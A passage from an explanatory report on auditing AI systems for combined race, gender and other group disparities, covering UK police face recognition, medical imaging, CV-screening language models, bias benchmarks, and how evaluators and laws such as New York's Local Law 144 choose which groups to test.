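| Group | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
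| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Black women still have the highest rate, but it is now about twice the average instead of nearly four times, and the differences for the new algorithm are not statistically significant. At a very strict setting, the new algorithm also missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. The old software missed Black men most often at a strict setting, so a force that switches algorithms cannot assume that the same group still needs the most monitoring.

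*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), published in November, calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports this for good photographs, a database of 180,000 images and a threshold inside the band. Correct matches should score lower with blurred pictures, and the best wrong match should score higher with 19 million stored faces, so the band could narrow or vanish. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images, so the setting matters as much for the new algorithm as it did for the old one.

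The change has also been slow. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. By November 2026 it promised that forces could start using the algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs first heard about the bias.

### Inspections, arrests and the Essex pause

At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined how forces use these searches, and it reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists several failures in the human checks the Home Office relies on. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors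 also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That finding is true on average, but it is misleading for Black men on the laboratory's figures at 0.8.

Wrongful arrests remain hard to count. Police forces had reported none from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Early in 2026, a man of South Asian heritage came forward after police had arrested him for a burglary 100 miles away because face search software confused him with someone else. Police held his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him before, when he was the victim of an attack, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. In the United States, FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least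 nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Nine cases are far too few to compare Black women with Black men, and the number depends as much on whom police search for as on the software's error rates.

A University of Cambridge study commissioned by Essex Police found a different kind of disparity in the force's live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. For the study, 188 actors walked past the force's camera vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than others. The group that the system recognises best is arguably the one at a disadvantage, because a Black person on the watchlist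 is more likely to be caught than a white person on it.

False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was one-quarter Black. If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six errors are too few to support any finding about combined groups. The sample included only around 47 Black actors, so even the rate of correct matches for Black women would be very uncertain. In a separate test of the same technology, the laboratory had found that it matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not significant.

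Essex paused its deployments, as the ICO disclosed in March 2026 in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force has since revised its procedures and told Wilding and Booth that it was confident it could start again. In later audit findings, the ICO rated compliance as better for live cameras than for retrospective searches and asked forces to check both accuracy and bias, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

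Such checks are due to become compulsory. In November 2026 the Home Office announced measures that include a requirement for independent testing for bias by "age, gender or race" and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. The announcement does not specify whether testers must combine those attributes or at which threshold they must test.

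## What audits of medical models, hiring tools and language models found

In most of the face analysis audits, Black women had the highest error rates. Outside face analysis, the worst-served group varies more. Black women also fare badly when models read chest X-rays, but Black men fared worst in two large experiments on CVs. With language models, which group is worst served often depends on what the auditor chose to measure.

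### Chest X-rays

A model that reads chest X-rays can do the most harm when it declares a sick patient healthy, because that patient may go untreated. *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) measured how often models gave the label "no finding" to patients who had a disease. The models were trained on three large collections of X-rays and on a mixture of sources. The error rate was higher for women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was higher still for some combined groups, such as Hispanic women.

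Those models learned from images with disease labels. Newer vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and a user can then ask about a disease in words. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang et al., 2025) tested such models on five datasets and compared them with board-certified radiologists. Relative to the radiologists, the models underdiagnosed marginalised groups, and underdiagnosis rates were higher still in combined groups such as Black women. The comparison is useful because the radiologists should have shown a similar gap if some groups' X-rays were simply harder to read.

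Such findings depend on how accurate the labels are. In the large public collections, software extracts most labels from radiologists' reports. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, more of that group's sick patients are wrongly labeled healthy, and a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Combined groups in medical data are also often small, especially for rarer diseases.

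### Names on CVs

Researchers can test a hiring tool by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the results. Only the name changes, so any consistent difference must come from the name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this with 554 real CVs, 571 job descriptions and nine occupations. They used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. For each job description they selected the 10% of CVs that matched it best, then checked whether one group's names appeared among them significantly more often than another's. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each pair of groups:

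| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

Black men fared worst by a wide margin. An audit by gender alone would have been misleading, because its results favoured men in 14 tests and women in only 3. Within both Black and white names, women did better than men more often than the reverse, though only slightly more often among white names. Unlike error rates, the overall counts need not be an average of the counts within each race, because each comparison takes its top 10% from a different pool of CVs and the counts ignore the size of each difference.

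The race results depend on how common the names are. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large body of text, to mirror the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to white names that were no more common than the Black ones, the overall result reversed, with Black names favoured in 14 tests and white names in 6. Some of the 27–0 result for white men over Black men may therefore be due to how common the names were rather than to race. This does not explain the difference between Black women and Black men, whose names were about equally common. The distinction may not matter much to an applicant, because a tool that marks down rare names will mark down more Black applicants in practice.

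Embedding models only rank documents by similarity, but chatbot models can also score them. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked one such model, GPT-3.5, to score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each CV's experience, education and skills at random from real distributions and gave it a random name. The table compares each group's results with those of white men. The last column shows the results if an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

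| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Black men again came last, but this time Black women came first. On race alone, GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.07 points below white ones, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level. This gap was small because two larger, opposite gaps partly cancelled out when averaged. Black women scored 0.16 points above white women, while Black men scored 0.30 below white men. Comparing white men with everyone else would have been even more misleading, because women and Black men together scored 0.10 points higher than white men.

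The effects were small but consistent, appearing both in jobs with many Black workers and in jobs with few. By rough arithmetic, Black men would be hired at about 0.91 times the rate of Black women, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A later version of the study covered several more models, and all of them scored women higher regardless of race, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*.

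GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, and its preference for women depends on the question asked. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models by how often they answered "yes" to a candidate. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, and it was the only model to favour men or to favour white candidates. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no gender gap. These results cover one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether white men now do worst. An and colleagues' data show that a race gap near zero can hide a penalty for Black men.

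Comparing groups only with each other can also miss a penalty that affects every named candidate, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with an identical CV that had no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score whenever the CV had a name, whether male or female, Black, Hispanic or white. A Claude model raised a well-qualified candidate's score for names of either gender, and a DeepSeek model raised it only for women's names. The direction of the effect varied with the model and the CV, so results for one kind of applicant are a poor guide to results for another.

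### A hiring tool in use

Experiments with swapped names isolate the effect of a name, but they do not show what happened to real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of people already in that role and used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

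With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no problem. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference; 10.6% still did after correction for multiple testing. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) estimates that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have gone forward if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most favoured group.

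The position works like a second attribute, and pooling many jobs makes the harm in some of them look smaller. Adding gender as a third attribute would be difficult because race is missing for 60% of the applicants and gender for 52%. An average position also had only about 86 applicants recorded as Black, so splitting them by gender would leave roughly 40 men and 40 women.

These records also can't be used to separate the tool's effect from differences in how people played the games. The tool received no names or photographs, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Adverse impact still occurred, which suggests that leaving names off applications would not be enough to prevent it.

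### Worse answers and biased descriptions

An audit of a language model can test whether the model works less well for some people, for example by giving them wrong answers or poorer explanations. It can also test whether the model writes about some groups in a biased way, for example by linking them with crime or incompetence. Biased description is a real harm, but it is not evidence of unequal performance. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of 24 studies, includes a result of each kind. One study tested performance and found no discernible gender bias when GPT-4 and Google Bard had to recognise emotions. Another examined description and found significant gender bias in recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5.

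Many audits labelled "intersectional" belong to the second kind. *Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues, 2026) used 260 sentences to measure how strongly five language models associate combinations such as race and gender with stereotypes, and how the association shifts when a model plays a character such as a "Black woman with disability in corporate America". GPT-4o scored −0.50 for gender and race in public health, meaning its associations ran against the stereotype. That score does not measure whether GPT-4o gives Black women good health advice. The choice of characters is also debatable, since the three "structurally advantaged" ones include an unemployed man from a poor rural background.

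### Explanations for Indian and American students

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, came closer to measuring what users receive. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, to explain science and mathematics problems to students described in the prompt by caste or race, income, college, gender, disability and other attributes. The Indian profiles also included the language of the student's schooling. They sampled 100 profiles per country from 5,184 possible combinations for India and 4,860 for the United States. They then estimated the school grade needed to follow each explanation. The problems stayed the same across profiles, and the profiles contained no information about ability.

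The gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Income had a significant effect in every model, ranging from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations, with richer students getting more complex explanations. Disability usually led to simpler text. On one set of problems, GPT-4o mini wrote explanations at grade 11.3 for American students without a disability and at grade 10.6 for disabled students, although GPT-OSS 20B sometimes did the opposite. Caste and race on their own mostly made no significant difference.

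An audit by caste alone would therefore have found little, but the effect of disability varied by caste. Disabled students from the Scheduled Tribes, one of the official categories that India uses for reserved college places, received explanations 1.06 grades simpler than other students from those tribes. The gap was 0.74 grades in the General category, which has no caste-based reservation, 0.68 among Other Backward Classes and 0.54 among Scheduled Castes. Two of the three disadvantaged categories thus had a smaller gap than the General category, so the disadvantages of caste and disability did not simply add up.

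Gupta and colleagues conclude that bias "compounds non-additively", so that combinations produce more than their parts predict. The 2.55-grade gap does not establish this, because two profiles that differ on seven or eight attributes would end up far apart even if the effects simply added up. Gupta and colleagues also report that students at India's elite engineering institutes got explanations about 2.6 grades simpler if they had been taught in Hindi or a regional language instead of English, a gap as large as the one for all the attributes together. *LLM GerryMandering* directly tests whether combined effects differ from the sum of their parts.

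It is also unclear whether simpler explanations are worse. The grade level comes from readability formulas, which measure features such as word and sentence length, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that any level teaches best. They print two explanations of the same circuit problem, one at grade 18.7 for a wealthy student at an elite institute and one at grade 8.4 for a poor, disabled student at a state college. Both get the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, which is wrong for alternating current (the answer is about 173). The student given the simpler explanation did lose something, because the model used its limited space for basic definitions, but the physics in the harder explanation was no better.

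### Right and wrong answers about combined groups

Multiple-choice questions have a correct answer, so evaluators don't have to judge an explanation. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on questions from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. A typical item describes two people from different combined groups and asks, for example, which of them stole the merchandise. Each item has an ambiguous version, where the text doesn't give enough information and the right answer is that one cannot tell, and a second version where the text makes the answer clear.

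The models mostly handled the ambiguous questions well, but a model that nearly always answers "unknown" gives few other answers in which to look for a pattern, so the fairness scores on these questions are less informative. When the text did give the answer, the models were more accurate on questions combining race with social class if the correct answer matched the stereotype. On questions combining race with gender, five of the six models were more accurate if the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. Testing only one of these combinations would therefore have misled an auditor about the other.

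Boufaied and colleagues also repeatedly asked each model the same questions and found that some models changed their answers more than others, and that none of the six was both fair and consistent throughout. Auditors who ask each question only once can mistake variation in a model's answers for a difference between groups.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger benchmark that measures both performance and description. It adds attributes to existing test items that mention only one, so that "female employee" might become "older female employee". This gave 479,066 new items, each paired with its original. Two of the four tasks have correct answers, such as deciding whether a text is biased. In the other two, the model continues a text or a conversation, and GPT-5.2 scores the result for bias from 0 to 100.

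These are some of the results for items about gender, before and after the addition of a race. F1 combines precision with the share of biased texts found, and 1 is perfect:

| Model | F1 at detecting bias: original | "White" added | "Black" added | Bias in its own text: original | "White" added | "Black" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
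| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 26.0 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 34.1 | 45.5 | 38.6 |

Nine of the ten models detected bias better when "Black" was added, and the tenth did not change. Adding "white" made every model's own text more biased, by 6.6 points on average, compared with an average change of 0.4 points for "Black". Developers may have trained models to be especially alert to prejudice against Black people. The added words may also have changed the meaning of some items, whose original labels Zhang and colleagues kept. A stereotype about women, for example, may be less obviously a stereotype when it is about white women. Experts confirmed 93.5% of the items they checked.

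None of Qwen3-8B's answers changed when a race was added, not even the wrong ones. Its steady score of 0.89 is probably not a sign of robustness, because a model that called every text biased would also never change its answers, and it would score 0.89 if about 80% of the texts were biased. Claude 3.5 scored much lower but at least reacted to the content, though not always well. When "white" was added, 44% of its correct answers became wrong and 15% of its wrong answers became correct, and an average score hides most of these changes.

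Inserting any word might change a model's performance, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the neutral word "standing" with five models on the other task that has correct answers. "Standing" lowered F1 by an average of 0.01, while "Black" raised it by 0.10, so the models were responding to race and not just to a longer sentence. The bias scores are less reliable because another language model, GPT-5.2, assigned them, although human raters agreed with it about the direction of change in 35 of 40 comparisons.

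In both benchmarks, the combined groups describe the people in the text, not the person using the model. Such errors matter to an employer who asks a model to summarise complaints about staff, but they do not show whether an older Black woman who uses the model herself gets worse help.

### What developers report

Outside researchers carried out nearly all of these audits. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers themselves published when releasing general-purpose models between 2018 and 2025. Of these reports, 121 (65%) contained nothing on unequal performance, and 125 (67%) contained nothing on stereotypes and other biased description.

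The evaluations that developers did report were often brief. On a scale from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one, evaluations of unequal performance averaged 1.33 at Google, 1.18 at OpenAI, 0.67 at Anthropic and 0 at xAI. Makers of multilingual models scored highest, such as EuroLLM with 3 and Cohere with 2. This suggests many of the published breakdowns are by language rather than by race, gender or disability.

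Some of the reasons are commercial. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies run such evaluations when they help to sell the product or when regulation requires them. Another interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation, and that performance gaps are less of a risk to it. Only 65 of the 186 reports mention unequal performance in any form, so at most 65 include results for combined groups.

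## Choosing groups from the intended use and the place of deployment

In the audits described so far, the worst-served group was sometimes Black women, sometimes Black men and sometimes older men. An auditor who had picked different groups would have missed that group. Nobody can test every combination. Sex and the seven categories of race and ethnicity that US employers report to the government make 14 combined groups. Adding two age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability raises the number to 56. Evaluators therefore have to choose which groups to test, and they can find harm only to the groups they choose.

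Besides the intended use, Mitchell and colleagues ask evaluators to consider the context of deployment, since some groups are more vulnerable than others to unjust treatment, depending on the situation. Combined with later advice, this gives a procedure:

1. State the use, the place, and who can be harmed by each type of error.
2. List the attributes that could change performance through the input, such as skin tone for a camera or accent for a microphone, along with equipment and surroundings that could do the same.
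3. List the attributes that mark people as vulnerable to unjust treatment in that place.
4. Decide which of these to cross with each other, and how deeply.
5. Record what the evaluation leaves out, and why.

The lists in steps 2 and 3 overlap only partly. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) notes that glasses, facial hair, hairstyle and pose all affect face analysis, as do race, gender, age and skin tone. Glasses belong on the list of things that change the input, although people rarely suffer injustice for wearing them. Caste belongs on the list of vulnerabilities for a chatbot in India, even if the evaluator sees no reason why the model would respond to it. Well-known audits have mostly looked at groups that are already disadvantaged, because a model that works badly for them may compound an existing injustice.

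### Who an error harms

The same face recognition software can harm different people depending on how it is used. When a camera compares passers-by with a watchlist, a false match harms the passer-by, whom the police may stop. In the UK police search of custody photographs, the National Physical Laboratory identified people already in the database as the ones harmed. Evaluators should therefore start with the people who walk past the camera when choosing groups for watchlist use, and with the people whose photographs the police hold when choosing groups for custody searches.

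The laboratory chose its three ethnic groups for their size in the population and in the arrest records, reasoning that differences between these groups matter most to policing. Arrest records are the better guide because photographs enter the database through arrests.

Size was a reasonable basis for choosing the ethnicities, but not for choosing the combined groups. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women account for about 1% of the total and Asian women for 0.7%. Keeping only the largest combined groups would have excluded Black women, who had by far the highest rate of false positives. The laboratory found this because it combined every ethnicity with gender and had at least 45 volunteers in each of the six groups.

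Another 8 women and 16 men took part under the heading "Mixed and Other", and the laboratory published no separate results for them. They made up 6% of the volunteers, and the census figures the laboratory cites imply that about 5% of people in England and Wales belong to none of the three main groups. Any estimate for 8 women would have been very rough. It might also have been too favourable, because all the custody photographs used to fill the test database came from the three main groups, so the software had fewer similar faces to confuse with theirs. Those are good reasons to draw no conclusion about these volunteers, but the laboratory could still have printed a row with their numbers and a warning.

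In the test, false positives were significantly rarer for people aged 42 and over, but the laboratory did not break the age results down by ethnicity or gender. Young Black women may therefore fare even worse than Black women as a whole. Splitting the 60 Black women into four age bands would have left about 15 in each, too few to tell whether this is so.

### Relevant factors and evaluation factors

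Omissions like these do less damage when readers can see them, and model cards have a place to record them. Under "relevant factors", developers list every factor that could foreseeably change the model's performance and explain how they identified these factors. Under "evaluation factors", they list the ones they tested. If the two lists differ, Mitchell and colleagues ask the developers to explain why.

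On the card for their smile detector, the lists differ a great deal:

| Kind of factor | Relevant | Evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | Gender, age, race, skin type | Gender, age |
| Instruments | Type of camera, type of lens | None |
| Environment | Lighting, humidity | None |

Mitchell and colleagues had no labels for skin type, and they recommend that a better test set include them, along with details of camera, lighting and humidity. Readers of the card thus learn that the detector may work worse on darker skin, which they could not tell from the results for gender and age.

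Cameras and lighting are on the list because they can affect some groups more than others. Poor light, for example, makes face detection worse for everyone, but Barocas and colleagues report a larger effect for people with darker skin. An evaluator who tests only in good light could find equal performance and miss a gap at night, so lighting is in effect another attribute to cross with skin tone.

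Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such conditions. Evaluators can use data that match real use, which is fairly easy, but chance patterns in those data can make the cause of a gap hard to identify. They can hold a condition constant, for instance by testing only people without glasses, but then they learn nothing about women who wear glasses. Or they can test every group across a range of conditions, which gives the strongest evidence but takes the most work.

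Equipment is easier to vary than people. The National Physical Laboratory photographed its volunteers with four kinds of camera, indoors and outdoors, so one Black woman could provide pictures for several conditions. But every new combination involving age or ethnicity requires new volunteers.

The intended use also affects how much a result matters. Mitchell and colleagues intended the smile detector mainly for younger people and for entertainment, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, but also for describing pictures to blind people. Its false detections of smiles on older men's faces hardly matter in an app that decorates teenagers' selfies, but they matter more when a blind man uses his phone to find out whether his father is smiling.

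A test set that matches the expected users may still be too narrow. For a workplace where most people resemble each other, Mitchell and colleagues suggest using one test set that reflects the staff and another that includes people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and older people. The second set covers visitors and future employees, whom the first would miss.

Few teams seem to keep such records. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), documentation of fairness requirements was largely inconsistent or absent, even among some senior staff. If nobody wrote down which groups a model was supposed to serve fairly, a later evaluator cannot tell whether a missing group was left out by mistake or on purpose.

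### Vulnerability depends on the place

Papers on fair machine learning often introduce a protected attribute, "e.g., race or gender", and then give a method that works the same way for any attribute. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) argues that the choice of attribute often matters. One widely used benchmark took stereotypes from the literature, such as the idea that women should not work in science and technology, and applied each one to every group. As a result, it tested models on the claim that Asians should not work in science and technology, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype.

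The relevant attributes also differ between countries. Gender matters nearly everywhere, but American racial categories may matter less elsewhere than caste, skin tone or membership of an ethnic group such as the Roma. A religion can be a minority faith in one country and the majority faith in another. Suppose a company uses an American hiring audit in a European country with a Romani minority. The audit's form has no category for Roma, so some Romani applicants would count as white and others as "two or more races" or unknown. The hiring tool could reject most of them while the results for each category stayed close to normal, because they would be averaged with larger groups.

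Local law is one source of categories, and it also varies. Wang notes that India's protections against discrimination cover caste but include no specific safeguards for age, that South Africa's cover HIV status, and that New Zealand's cover political opinion. The same attribute can also need different cut-offs in different countries. US employment law protects workers from the age of 40, but a popular benchmark for language models compares people over 60 with everyone younger. The benchmark would therefore place a 50-year-old who lost a job to a younger applicant in the younger comparison group.

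Population figures can mislead in the same way. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's. An evaluator in Anchorage using national statistics might leave out one of the largest groups the model will serve.

People who fit none of the usual categories also need separate consideration. Classifying Americans only as Black or white leaves out about 11% of them, and classifying them only as men or women leaves out 1–2%. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful.

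Wang asks evaluators to justify carrying a method or a list of groups from one setting to another, but does not want a new method for every attribute. Comparing wages makes sense for nearly any group, and adding a label for disability to an existing test can reveal harms that nobody had measured. Asking for a justification seems reasonable, particularly as most research comes from a few places. A survey that Wang cites found that 84% of the papers it analysed from a leading fairness conference used participants from Western countries, and 63% used only Americans.

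### Which attributes to cross, and how deeply

Michael Madaio and colleagues interviewed 33 practitioners about designing disaggregated evaluations, and one difficulty was deciding which stakeholders and demographic groups to focus on. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) cites earlier research on high-stakes decisions that found the same problem.

Wang illustrates one way to do it with a chatbot that tutors students in introductory algebra. Four attributes make the list, each with its own concern:

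- **Gender:** the tutor should treat students alike.
- **Race:** unequal treatment is a concern here too, but word problems that suit a student's culture and language can help with learning, so identical answers are not necessarily the goal.
- **Age:** the content has to suit adolescents without talking down to adults.
- **Learning ability:** this is probably the most relevant attribute of all.

Sexual orientation and marital status are not on the list. Wang would examine combinations of attributes only where the evaluator has a specific hypothesis about them. This answers a common worry among computer scientists that crossing attributes leads to an endless number of groups. The number grows out of control only if the evaluator has no particular use in mind, and Crenshaw made her case with only two races and two sexes.

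Relying on hypotheses is risky because few people would have predicted several of the results in earlier sections, such as a smile detector doing worst on older men, or GPT-3.5 marking down Black men's CVs while favouring Black women's. Wang's earlier paper with Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), gives broader advice. It recommends evaluating models on the finest groups available, with error bars, and reporting results for larger groups alongside. If a dataset lacks an attribute that experts consider important, the paper suggests collecting that attribute, with due regard for privacy.

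A distinction from Barocas and colleagues partly reconciles the two. A confirmatory evaluation tests a stated hypothesis and has to rule out other explanations for a gap, such as lighting or differences in pose. This is feasible only for a few groups with many people in each. An exploratory evaluation can cover many more groups because its results are leads to follow up. Barocas and colleagues consider most of the famous audits exploratory. An evaluator can do both by recruiting enough people for a few combinations chosen in advance, then searching the rest for unexpected results. Automated methods can help with that search, but anything it finds needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

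How deep to go also depends on other decisions that Barocas and colleagues describe:

- **Purpose.** Showing that a gap exists takes less data than finding its cause. Wang adds that one clear disparity on any attribute is enough to refute a claim that a model is fair, while a legal assessment has to cover the attributes that the law protects.
- **Who does the testing.** Developers know their system and can act on the results. Outsiders can be more credible and may notice gaps that developers overlook, but usually they can see only the system's outputs.
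- **Timing.** A test before release can prevent harm. A test afterwards can use the records of people the system has judged.
- **The part under test.** Software has to detect a face before it can identify it. If the test set contains only faces that the software detected, the people it failed to detect drop out of the results, and a group with many such failures looks better served than it is.
- **Place.** A laboratory test leaves out local lighting and the behaviour of the staff who act on the output. A test on site includes them, at greater cost.

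Most of this advice rests on argument and experience, but Wang and colleagues tested one part of it. They trained models on 2018 census data from California for tasks such as predicting whether someone's journey to work took more than 20 minutes. They treated all Asian and Pacific Islander people as a single group in one version, split them into two groups in another, and into more than ten in a third, including Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. For every model, they measured the largest difference in true positive rates between any two groups from the most detailed version.

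Training with the finest labels did not always give the fairest model, even though the test used the same labels. On the journey data, the smallest difference, 0.03, came from a training method by Kearns and colleagues that used only two groups. Models may learn quirks of the few people in a very small group, and some groups may be similar enough to gain from being combined. The best division varied with the data and the training method, so Wang and colleagues advise developers to start from knowledge of the context and then experiment.

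They found a similar result for people who chose "Other" as their race. In the 2000 census, 97% of these people also identified as Hispanic, which suggests that "Other" was a coherent group rather than a catch-all category. Treating it as a separate group often gave the most accurate predictions about employment. For income, no approach was consistently best, so knowing the category's history was not enough to decide how to group people.

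This freedom to merge groups applies only to training. If Wang and colleagues had tested the same models on a single Asian and Pacific Islander group, the results would not have shown the differences between, for example, Hmong and Japanese people.

### Groups fixed by law

Sometimes regulations determine which groups an evaluator must analyze. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, the law behind the HireVue audit. Its rules, set out in *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), require auditors of hiring tools to calculate impact ratios for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for all 14 combinations. The categories come from a federal form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce.

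The rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The tool selected 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%, the highest rate of any combined group. It selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. Their impact ratio is

41.2% ÷ 52.2% = 0.789

which falls just below four-fifths. No ratio for sex alone is below 0.979 and none for race or ethnicity alone is below 0.84, so only the combined table shows a possible problem. With 17 applicants the evidence is thin, however. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

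After comments from employers, vendors, advocacy groups and others, DCWP let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women in the example are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, for Black men, and every remaining group would pass the four-fifths rule. In the HireVue audit of adaptability, the auditor could also lawfully have omitted the ratio of 0.79 for women of two or more races, who were about 0.6% of the applicants.

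An auditor who excludes a group must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. But the 2% limit is a poor guide to whether a result is reliable, because precision depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. In an audit of a million applicants, an auditor may leave out a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a very precise estimate. The department's other example has 168 applicants, and a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men stays in because it makes up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the rate for Hispanic men had been slightly lower, every other group would have been compared with those four applicants.

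In practice, the exclusion mostly affects Indigenous people. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often reported no ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. They also cite an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), which found that 20% of 386 ratios from 13 audits had missing information, again mainly for Indigenous groups.

Fixing the groups in law has advantages. Employers cannot pick the comparisons that make them look good, audits of different tools use the same categories, and nobody can skip the combined groups just because they take more work. But auditors rarely test attributes that the law leaves out. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read kept strictly to the required categories. Local Law 144 does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, although discrimination on these grounds has long been a concern in employment.

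It is also unclear how many employers comply. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, nearly all of which use software to track job applications. Some of that software falls outside the law, which covers only tools that carry decisive weight in a decision. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem. The published audits also have large gaps, and 83% of them lacked race or sex data for some applicants.

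Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

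### A worked choice for a hospital speech recogniser

For most uses, no law prescribes the groups. Suppose a public hospital in a large US city wants software that listens to appointments and drafts notes for the patient's record. Appointments are in English, but many patients speak Spanish at home. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.)

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On its own it is a poor fit for medicine, because missing a single word can reverse the meaning, as when the software turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". The hospital therefore also counts errors in drug names, doses and negations.

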